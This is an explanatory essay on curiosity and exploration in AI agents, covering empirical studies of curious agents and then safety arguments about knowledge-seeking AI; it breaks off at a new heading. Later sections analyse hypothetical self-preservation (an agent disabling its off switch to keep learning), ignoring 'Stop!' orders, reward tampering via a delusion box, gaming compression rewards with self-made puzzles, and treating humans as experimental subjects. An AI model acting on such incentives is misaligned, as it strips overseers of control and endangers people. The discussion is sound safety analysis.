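The finding about information gain has changed between versions of the study. An early workshop abstract, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), linked people's progress to entropy, empowerment and information gain. In the 2025 preprint, Lidayan and colleagues found links to entropy and empowerment but not to information gain. The published version links adults' achievement scores to all three, but children's overall scores only to entropy and empowerment. The preprint and the published version have the same numbers of adults and children and the same definition of information gain, so the difference probably comes from the analysis. The link between information gain and progress is therefore much less certain than the other two.

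One reason may be that this measure counts an action whether or not it has any effect. A player who tried to make a sword in front of every tree, rock and cow would get full credit for each first attempt. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children do roughly this. They try as many things as adults, but fewer of their attempts work, perhaps because they know less about what is likely to work.

The other two links, to entropy and empowerment, may partly follow from how the study defines those terms. A player's state includes the tools and materials they carry, so someone who makes more things automatically visits more states, which tends to raise entropy. Empowerment is a total over those states, so it tends to rise too. A correlation also can't show that people were trying to increase either quantity, and the study didn't test whether rewarding agents for empowerment would help.

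The agents rewarded for entropy had lower entropy than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues measured entropy over a simplified description of the game: what the player was facing, carrying and gaining. But the agents had to estimate it from everything in view, where a slightly different arrangement of trees counted as something new. They may have spent their time on variation that didn't matter, like an agent in front of a noisy TV.

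The sample was also small and not very representative. The adults came from one university campus, and most participants had played video games before. Lidayan and colleagues recruited 51 children but left out those under 8, who found the game too difficult.

Many players talked to themselves, which may help explain how people explore when nobody gives them a goal. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who spent a larger share of their remarks on goals, such as "I need meat!", also reached more achievements per life. The correlation was strong (0.80), but it is tentative with only ten children, and those who were already doing well may simply have had more goals to talk about. Some artificial agents also find something to do when they have no task. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes language-model agents that invented games.

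## What does curiosity mean for agents built on language models?

The agents that invented games on a virtual island ran on a language model and received no reward for novelty. Whether they were curious depends on what curiosity requires. Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents explore through sampling rather than curiosity.

A language model takes a text, called its context, and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights normally stay fixed after training, so the same context gives the same probabilities. A developer can get more varied behaviour by picking less probable tokens, generating many answers and keeping the best, or adding retrieved documents to the context, but these methods don't change the weights. An agent like Plan2Explore, by contrast, keeps training its world model on what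 it finds.

### Five requirements

Amayuelas and colleagues derive their requirements from earlier work on artificial curiosity. An agent can be curious about a subject that somebody else picked, so the last row of the table applies only to open-ended curiosity.

| Requirement | What the agent does | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | predicts how the world will respond to its actions | compare its predictions with what happens |
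| Update from interaction | improves these predictions during the episode, from what it observes | check that its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent without the observations |
| Act to learn | chooses actions because it expects to learn from them | check that it prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and that the preference disappears without the intrinsic reward |
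| Retain the gain | keeps the improvement once the observations have left its context | clear the context but keep the memory, then clear both |
| Choose what to investigate | sets its own questions | none |

A curious agent studying a new material would work out what each of its hypotheses predicts, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and use the result to choose the next experiment. An agent is only sampling if it generates many hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context.

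Many well-known systems fall short of this. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves code that worked but never scores a prediction about the world. AlphaEvolve improves programs, but people supply the problem and the scoring function. WorldLLM comes closer because it keeps hypotheses about its environment in plain language, revises them as it observes more, and uses their prediction errors to choose actions. However, people still define which hypotheses it can consider.

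Language models do learn from their context during an episode, even though their weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, and grant that such learning can meet the requirements to predict and to update. Fixed weights alone therefore don't rule out curiosity. But learning from context doesn't make the agent choose actions for what it would learn from them, and the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but current methods do so between training episodes, too late to affect the agent's next action in the current one.

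### Agents that ignore what they find

Agents with tools can also run commands and see the results. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interacting with the world isn't the same as learning from it, and cite an experiment in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, as a file or a documented command, and recorded whether the agent used it.

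| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, calendars and similar apps) | over 90% | at most 6% |

On Terminal-Bench, raising one model's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased how often it used the solution from 11% of runs to 37%. Giving agents a special file-editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had seen, perhaps because they fell back on habits learned with such tools. Narrow training had a similar effect. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld used the planted solution less often than one fine-tuned on varied command-line tasks. It solved more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt (44% against 35%), but slightly fewer when both models had ten attempts.

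Some agents may have ignored the solution because using it looked like cheating. The study also measured agents' actions, not whether their predictions improved, so it only indirectly supports the claim that they don't learn from interaction. All three models tested had open weights, and stronger commercial models might behave differently.

### Can learning from context support curiosity?

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tried to use learning from context as a reward. They trained a network to predict observations in many simulated environments, then fixed its weights. A separate policy learned to collect data that improved the network's predictions when added to the network's context. This avoids retraining a world model after every observation.

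Their main reward hides one observation and measures how much worse the network then predicts everything that follows:

r = Σ [log p(later observation | history) − log p(later observation | history without this one)]

This reward extends the one in Azar and colleagues' NDIGO by using all the remaining observations instead of a single later one. As with NDIGO, the agent gets no reward for watching coin flips. But it also gets no reward for what it sees at the end of an episode, because there is no later observation to predict. The reward is therefore more accurate in longer episodes.

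This works when the result of each action doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that in that case the average reward approaches the expected information gain as the episode gets longer. They also proved that no reward computed from a finite number of the network's predictions can match information gain in every environment where the state carries over from step to step. For example, watching the drifting object that distracted some of the NDIGO agents can keep earning reward even after the agent has learned how the object moves.

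In one test, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisy in some squares of a checkerboard. In another, it played the code-breaking game Mastermind, sometimes with one colour that the game replaced at random before marking the guess. Rewarding surprise worked well in Mastermind without noise, but with noise it did worse than choosing at random in both tests. Rewarding improved predictions still worked well with noise, and on the checkerboard it did as well as training directly on the final test score.

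The networks were small and trained on these same kinds of environment. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that a network trained on random data may predict badly on the unusual data a curious policy collects. The network also loses what it has learned when its context is cleared, so the method doesn't meet the requirement that the gain be retained.

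### Novelty bonuses for reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. In one common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The model can settle early on a few ways of answering and leave better ones untried, so researchers add novelty bonuses.

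The hash counts mentioned earlier were only a preliminary experiment in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring codes, so the counts hardly distinguished them. The main method instead measures how surprising an answer is to the model that wrote it. For an answer of T tokens, the surprise is

B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token)

and the total reward is

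r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the surprise, κ limits the bonus to a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the bonus is 0.1 for a confident answer and 0.3 for an unusual one. Correct answers then earn 1.1 or 1.3, and wrong ones −0.9 or −0.7. Training favours unusual correct answers most and penalises confident mistakes most.

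A second version works with PPO, which also trains a network to estimate how much reward an answer will earn. *CDE* trains up to 16 such estimators on different samples of the data and uses their disagreement as the bonus. The table shows the average percentage of problems a 4-billion-parameter model solved on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
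| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| GRPO with surprise bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| PPO with 16 estimates | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 |

The surprise bonus raised the average from 48.2% to 50.6%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so this gain is less than one extra problem per attempt. It also depended on ending the bonus, since the average stayed at 48.2% when the bonus's weight was constant. A strong early bonus that stopped abruptly worked best. A more distinctive benefit was that the bonus kept the model from becoming as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, which gradually happened in ordinary GRPO training.

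Amayuelas and colleagues object that the surprise bonus measures the model's surprise at its own output, not at the world. A model can receive the bonus without learning anything about how its environment responds. The objection is weaker for the disagreement bonus, which compares estimates of the reward that the answer checker will return. But both bonuses apply only during training, so neither makes the finished model curious about a new problem.

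### Curiosity about a computer screen

Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenExplorer*, used a reward that does depend on the world. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters, which takes images as well as text, to operate a Linux desktop by mouse and keyboard. A world model predicts the next screen from the current screen and the action, and the agent earns

r = 1 − similarity(predicted screen, actual screen)

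once for the image and once for the text on it. The agent also earns rewards for changing the screen, for reaching screens unlike earlier ones, and for describing its intention in words that match what is on display. An action in the wrong format earns nothing.

Training raised the average diversity of the screens ScreenExplorer visited from 0.21 to 0.51, where 0 means all screens look alike. A model from the same family with 72 billion parameters scored 0.43, and OpenAI's computer-use model scored 0.35. However, only ScreenExplorer had trained on this desktop with rewards closely related to the diversity measure.

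Without the world model's reward, the agent struggled even to produce valid actions. Niu and colleagues attribute this to rewards that varied too little, since GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of different actions. If so, the world model's reward may have helped partly by adding variation rather than by measuring surprise. Pathak and colleagues tested that possibility for ICM by using random numbers as the reward, and a similar test would be useful here.

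The noisy-TV problem also appeared on the desktop, where agents got stuck clicking the first news item or opening video sites, which always had something new.

### Using a model to judge what is interesting

Rewarding learning progress keeps an agent from seeking out pure noise, but it doesn't keep the agent from spending its time on trivial learning. Suppose the three-room world had a thousand copies of room B, each with a slightly different rule. The agent could make progress in every one, so it might never do anything else.

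*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) measures an agent's progress with regular tests and uses a language model to judge whether a task is interesting, given what the agent can already do. It divides the probability of practising a boring task by 1,000. MAGELLAN instead uses a language model to estimate progress.

The researchers tested this in a version of Crafter without the survival element. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. The table shows the median number of tasks, over ten runs, that the agent learned to complete at least 20% of the time.

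| How the agent chose tasks | All tasks | Interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 |

OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own definition of "interesting" instead of the language model's judgement. But that definition was unusually clear, and the language model's instructions included examples of the choices the researchers wanted. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed task list, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the tasks and write code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent again learned more tasks with OMNI than with either alternative.

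*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to images. GPT-4 compared pairs of images from earlier exploration and picked the more interesting one in each pair. The researchers trained a reward function on these choices, and the agent's world model learned to predict that reward. The agent first heads for situations it expects to be interesting. Once there, it gives more weight to ensemble disagreement so that it tries something new.

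On a simulated desk, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the robot's arm, and an agent with random network distillation mostly waved it around the centre and hit buttons. SENSEI's agent handled most objects more often than either. Rewarding the agent only for interesting situations wasn't enough, though. In a dungeon game, an agent trained this way carried a key to a locked chest and then stayed beside it, because opening the chest would have ended the episode and stopped the reward.

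Agents also learned two later dungeon tasks faster with world models from SENSEI's exploration than with world models from Plan2Explore's. But SENSEI had more experience in total, because it had already used 500,000 steps of Plan2Explore's data to build its reward. Amayuelas and colleagues consider SENSEI close to meeting their standard, but its measure of what is interesting is fixed before exploration begins, so the agent doesn't choose for itself what to investigate.

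### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used no reward in *Is this machine playing?*. Thirteen agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of a simulated island, without a task. Each agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's context but kept its memory files. If the agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue.

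The agents built towers, drew patterns with blocks, went bowling and ran experiments on the island's physics. A file in their workspace read, "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." To test how much this mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file and with shorter instructions. The range of activities showed no clear difference. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full instructions but did far fewer kinds of things. The choice of model therefore seems to have mattered more than the instruction to be curious, although five runs are too few to rule out a smaller effect from the instruction.

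The researchers then gave the experienced agents one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 newcomers that used the same model but had empty memory files. When asked to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest peak, experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 and newcomers 3.5. Eight experienced agents each built more than two five-block towers, compared with two newcomers. The groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower. Since the newcomers had no experience, the comparison doesn't show whether free exploration teaches more than 30 hours of assigned practice would.

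Researchers deleted notes from the agents' memory files and found that the skills were stored there. One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without its notes on that discovery, it built two towers instead of six. Another had wrongly recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once that note was deleted. Six agents found that throwing an object in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known.

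These deletions resemble the test for retaining the gain, except that they measured task success rather than prediction accuracy. The agents also set their own goals and designed experiments. It is harder to show that they acted in order to learn, because they have no intrinsic reward to remove and their actions are chosen inside the language model. For systems like these, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend concluding only that nobody has yet demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent.

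## Would an agent that wanted only to learn be safe?

Today's language-model agents may not be curious, but some people hope far more capable ones will be, and see curiosity as a way to keep them safe. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal an AI could have. He expected it to lead to science and art, because both help an observer find a shorter description of what it sees. He also expects curious machines to find people interesting.

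Elon Musk made a similar argument in July 2023, when he introduced his AI company, xAI. He wanted to build a "maximally curious" AI, and he thought an AI that was trying to understand the universe would want to keep people around because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He also argued that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, as Scott Alexander quotes him in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

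SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026. Its stock-market filing, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*, lists "to understand the true nature of the universe" among the company's aims. ChainCatcher reproduces a passage that describes xAI's model, Grok, as truth-seeking. In an interview broadcast in October 2026, Musk still hoped AI would seek truth and stay curious, since a curious AI might prefer humanity to keep developing and to spread to other planets, according to a Chinese-language summary in 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). In December he suggested a different goal, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026): an AI could maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. That is closer to empowerment than to curiosity, except that the AI would increase people's options instead of its own.

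### Agents defined by what they learn

In 2011, long before xAI existed, Laurent Orseau defined agents that want only to learn. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of several theoretical agents, gives a motive that resembles Musk's, which is that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't depend on anyone's arbitrary choice of reward. Once its designer has decided which worlds the agent considers possible and how probable each one is, the amount it learns from an observation can be calculated.

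Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats the world as an unknown computer program. AIXI begins with every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards any that make a wrong prediction. Let ρ(h) be the total weight of the programs that still agree with the history h. The knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions to maximise

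u(h) = −ρ(h)

at a fixed number of steps into the future. The less weight is left, the more possibilities the agent has ruled out.

Suppose eight programs are possible, each with a weight of 1/8. If all eight predict the same result for an experiment, ρ stays at 1. If four predict one result and four another, ρ falls to 1/2 whichever result occurs. If one program predicts a different result from the other seven, ρ falls to 1/8 with probability 1/8 and to 7/8 with probability 7/8, an average of 0.78. The agent therefore prefers the even split, and three such experiments can identify the correct program.

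This measure works only if the world isn't random. Each fair coin flip halves the probability of the agent's history, so after 100 flips ρ has shrunk by a factor of about 10³⁰ even though the agent has learned nothing. A closely related agent, which maximises entropy, has the same problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts this agent from working out which world it is in. In the three-room world, it would stay in room C.

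According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed this in 2013 by rewarding information gain, which is zero for a coin the agent already knows to be fair. Plan2Explore's theory uses the same quantity, but their agent computes it over all computable worlds instead of estimating it from an ensemble.

Both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent are proven to be strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in any deterministic computable world, the value of the agent's policy approaches that of the best knowledge-seeking policy. An agent that wants reward has to decide when to stop exploring and collect it, and can stop too early, but a knowledge-seeking agent never faces that choice. However, the theorem only covers how well the agent learns, and nothing in the agent's utility function depends on what happens to people.

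### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked what such agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which passes observations through unchanged until the agent programs it to alter them. The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as tampering with the hardware that delivers a robot's reward.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
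|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in its observations | shows itself the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show the goal achieved | shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions | shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | avoids using it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing, rewards range from 0 to 1, and it expects an average of 0.5 without using the box. Trying the box is worth more than P. Not trying it is worth less than 0.5P + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds two thirds, and possibly at lower values.

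The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. Suppose there are 64 equally probable programs and 16 of them include a delusion box. Once the agent is sure that it has a box, only those 16 programs remain possible, so ρ is 16/64, or 0.25. If it then programs the box to show a film, all 16 programs predict the same film, and ρ stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. By studying the world behind the box, it can rule out all but one program and reduce ρ to 1/64, about 0.016.

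Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. They offer "arguments" for most of these claims instead of formal proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that can already predict the true environment, though they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. Their example also depends on the box doing only what the agent programs it to do. If the agent could connect the box to a source of coin flips, ρ would fall with every flip, so an agent that maximised −ρ(h) would choose to watch, unlike an information-seeking agent.

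The television that distracted prediction-error agents in Burda and colleagues' maze was something like a delusion box for trained agents. So resistance to the delusion box depends on rewarding knowledge exactly, and agents rewarded with a substitute that is easier to compute, such as prediction error, can lack it.

An agent can also get this resistance without curiosity. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its raw observations, an approach that Bill Hibbard described in 2012. An agent that wants a real cup of tea gains nothing by making its camera show one, because its model of the world still contains no tea. This approach needs an accurate model, but it works for goals other than learning.

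An agent that pursues its goal in the real world instead of faking success can still be unsafe. Ring and Orseau consider such an agent well behaved, so a knowledge-seeking agent meets their standard even if its experiments are harmful.

### Encrypted boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected to Schmidhuber's proposal from the audience in 2009, and he returned to the subject in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He accepted that science helps an agent to compress its observations. But an agent that wanted as much compression progress as possible, he argued, would do better to build a machine like this:

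1. The machine generates a random key and keeps it secret.
2. It uses the key to encrypt something very regular, such as a million zeros, and shows the agent the result.
3. It reveals the key, then starts again with a new one.

Without the key, the encrypted zeros look like coin flips, so the agent needs a million bits to store them. With a 128-bit key, it can replace them with the instruction "encrypt a million zeros with this key", which takes a few hundred bits if it already knows the encryption method. Each round therefore earns it almost a million bits of reward. Learning the rule in room B from a thousand numbers earned it at most 1,000 bits, and only once.

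The machine has to choose the key itself, because an agent that already knew the key could compress the zeros immediately. Whether the trick keeps working depends on how the agent calculates its progress. If the key has to become part of the compressor, as it might in a neural network that adjusts its weights, every new key counts as an improvement. But the agent might instead run its old and new compressors on the same history, which by now includes the key. A compressor that had learned to try later data as keys for earlier data would then find the short description without improving further, so the agent would get no reward from the second round.

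That weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because the agent could switch to a new encryption method or build a different kind of puzzle. It would still be rewarded for solving puzzles it had created only to solve. The thousand copies of room B would cause the same problem without any cryptography.

Information gain is much harder to exploit this way. Everything the machine displays follows from the key, so an agent that understands the machine can learn at most 128 bits per round, however long the encrypted message is. The theoretical agents have unlimited computing power, so they could find the key from the message alone by trying every possibility, and would learn nothing from the final step. The trick works only on an agent that can't do this. Schmidhuber defines compression progress for observers with limited computing power, which makes his version more realistic but also leaves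 it open to the trick.

As a forecast, the encrypted box is conjecture. The curious agents in experiments so far couldn't have designed one, and some of their reward functions wouldn't have rewarded it. For example, an ensemble trained on encrypted zeros would soon predict 0.5 for every bit, and the disagreement among its members would fade as it does for coin flips. Researchers have observed a simpler version of the same problem, in which agents settle on easy sources of reward that the designers hadn't wanted, such as firing a gun to change the picture or opening one video site after another. Yudkowsky's argument does refute the claim that science and art are obviously the best ways to maximise compression progress, and the strategy he describes doesn't involve people at all.

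### Being interesting to an experimenter

Alexander's objection to Musk applies even to an AI that really does find people more interesting than anything else. He notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. Such an AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. It might prefer to dissect a few thousand people and then run simulations, or replace people with another intelligent species once it had learned enough about them.

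The formal definitions support part of this. An agent that maximises information gain would learn almost nothing from another peaceful year of a society it already understands, but it could learn a great deal from conditions that no society has ever lived under. If it can test only one change at a time, it also has a reason to keep a comparison group. Schmidhuber wanted curious agents to get bored, and that boredom would make the agent move on from people too. Alexander points out that scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and then gone back to other experiments.

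Musk may well be right that humanity is more interesting than no humanity, but the agent would also compare leaving people alone with every other use of the same land, energy and matter. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that healthy and free people are an inefficient means of producing truths, even for an AI that cared about truth above all else. Like Alexander's predictions, this is a conjecture about systems that don't exist, but it needs only the weak assumption that a very capable agent's best way to get information from a planet isn't the one people would choose for themselves.

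The best reply on Musk's side is that people are irreplaceable. An agent that destroyed humanity would lose all future observations of it, some of which might prove valuable in ways the agent can't yet judge, and this uncertainty gives it a reason to be careful. But the reason is only to preserve its access to information about people, and a complete set of scans or a small population in captivity might serve that purpose just as well.

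### Resources, shutdown and irreversible experiments

In the October interview, Musk also suggested that a superintelligent AI might have as little interest in controlling people as people have in interfering with chimpanzees in a forest. This isn't very reassuring, because chimpanzees are endangered, and much of the harm comes from people clearing their forests for other purposes. A knowledge-seeking agent has other purposes too, such as acquiring more computers and laboratories, because these would usually let it learn faster whatever it is studying.

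An agent that wanted only to learn would also have a reason to avoid being shut down. Suppose it expects to learn 1 bit a day for the next 1,000 days, and its operators plan to shut it down tonight. Disabling the off switch would take a day, so the agent would give up 1 bit to avoid losing all 1,000. It would therefore prefer to disable the switch, even if nobody had programmed it to fear death.

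Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion about their own agent. In the second half of their paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. The knowledge-seeking agent then has to prevent such changes, because a modified agent might no longer choose informative actions. They write that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". They also argue that it still differs from an agent that only wants to survive, which could stay in room A forever if that were the safest place. The knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing there, so it would leave, and it would accept some danger if it could learn enough.

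An ideal agent would have these incentives if it maximised knowledge over a long period in a world where people could interfere with it. The evidence from trained agents is much weaker. Some curious agents in games learned to avoid dying, but only when dying sent them back to something familiar, and they had no operators to resist or resources to hoard.

Limiting how far ahead the agent looks would give it less reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. With a three-day horizon, the agent in the example would lose only 3 bits by being shut down, hardly more than it would lose by disabling the switch. But a short horizon makes irreversible experiments more attractive. Suppose the agent can learn 5 bits about fire on the first day by burning down a library, or 1 bit a day by reading the books. Over three days, it would learn more by burning the library.

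| Horizon | Burn the library | Read the books |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| 100 days | 5 bits | 100 bits |

An agent with a short horizon would burn a library that one with a long horizon would keep and read. The argument that people are irreplaceable therefore needs a long horizon, but that also gives the agent far more to lose from being switched off and so a stronger incentive to resist shutdown. Even then, the agent protects the library only if it can foresee the loss. There is also a theorem that agents that explore enough to do well in every possible world eventually try even actions that could destroy them.

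### From ideal agents to trained ones

Most curious agents built so far don't want only to learn, because they also receive a task reward. A well-designed curiosity bonus shrinks as the world becomes familiar, though it can return when the agent finds a new place. If shutdown would deprive such an agent of 1,000 bits of future learning and each bit is worth 0.0001 points, curiosity gives it a 0.1-point incentive to resist. When the task is worth hundreds of points, the task reward has much more influence on whether the agent resists. Small bonuses are therefore a good answer to fears about curiosity in ordinary agents, but they don't support Musk's argument, which depends on curiosity being strong enough to override whatever else the AI might want to do with people.

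Training adds another difficulty, because a trained agent learns whatever its training happened to reinforce, whereas the theoretical agents maximise their utility functions by definition. Alexander imagines developers who reward an AI for every action that looks curious. The AI explores the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity they can think of. But its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and once it was powerful enough, the easiest way to achieve that could be to empty the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would make the world harder to know.

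These examples are deliberately extreme, and Alexander says the problem isn't worse for xAI than for other developers. But he thinks curiosity makes it harder to solve in practice. Developers can train today's models to follow instructions in ordinary office work and find some of their faults while the models are still weak. It is less clear what a maximally curious model would do in an office, so its developers would get less practice before the stakes were high. They also couldn't count on its help with safety research, because it might find other subjects, such as insects, more interesting.

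Alexander's last objection is that making curiosity an AI's only goal is hard to undo. Developers can tell an AI that follows orders to be as curious as possible, then say "Stop!" if it begins to dissect people. An AI that is only curious would treat that order as just another observation. This comparison assumes that developers can reliably make an AI follow orders, but Alexander wrote in 2023 that researchers hadn't yet managed to give an AI any goal with reasonable certainty.

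## How can exploration be kept from doing harm?

Even an agent with a harmless goal can do damage while it learns how the world works. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent certain to become optimal in every computable world will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if something in its world could destroy it, because it has to try everything.

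### Why thorough exploration is fatal

The agent in the theorem receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and cannot start over. It is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every world that a computer program could generate, the value of its policy approaches the best value still possible from its current position. The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever.

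The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a red button is always within reach, and the agent presses it nine times and then never again.

1. Some other computable world is identical to the real one until the tenth press, which brings the maximum reward forever.
2. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it wouldn't press the button a tenth time in the other world either.
3. In that world, it would go on earning less than the maximum when one more press would bring it. It would never become optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.

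The argument applies to any number of presses and any computable sequence of actions, so the agent must keep repeating every such sequence for as long as the opportunity recurs. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The agent can avoid destruction only if the danger moves permanently out of its reach. Cohen and colleagues call this outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't find any way to destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

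They discuss three agents known to be asymptotically optimal. Two of these explore by maximising information gain, like the knowledge-seeking agents of the previous section. The result applies to all three even if the world contains a heaven.

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary trained agents, because nobody can guarantee that they will become optimal in every computable world. They usually explore less as training goes on and settle for a policy that works. The theorem also gives no time limit for the destruction, which could take longer than any agent will run, so it doesn't predict that a curious robot will wreck itself. It does show that designers of agents for dangerous worlds should aim for something other than asymptotic optimality. AIXI, for example, isn't asymptotically optimal and can decline further experiments that it judges too risky.

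Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that asymptotic optimality is not a good description of success. An agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal because nothing it could do there would be any better. They give the example of two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) concludes from the same problem that every useful guarantee needs an additional assumption.

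### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Choosing the book takes very little prior knowledge, but R-max and dithering don't use any. According to the paper, deep exploration could be more harmful than dithering because a coherent bad plan can do more damage than scattered random moves. Designers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they can't list every way an agent running a power grid might fail.

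The paper describes six approaches:

- optimise for the worst case or for low risk instead of the average reward
- learn from demonstrations
- explore in simulation
- stay where mistakes are recoverable
- take only actions from which a trusted policy could recover
- check risky actions with a human

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves deliberate exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot or an existing program known to be safe. Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs, except when it lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from following the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Since it has only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

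They tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose 6.7% of Mentee's actions.

Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee can still walk into danger when it isn't exploring if its beliefs about an unfamiliar place are wrong. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either keep asking for help forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.

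The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues assumes that advice for one situation is nearly right for similar ones, so the agent asks only when a situation is unlike any it knows. Its questions then become rarer, and so do its losses compared with the mentor. However, if n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total loss over T steps grows like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

With n = 10, doubling the length of the run reduces the average loss per step by only about 3%.

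Human mentors also have to pay attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines two self-driving car accidents and concludes that the main cause was how people used the safety features, not how the features worked. In one case, US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

### Assuming the worst about the unknown

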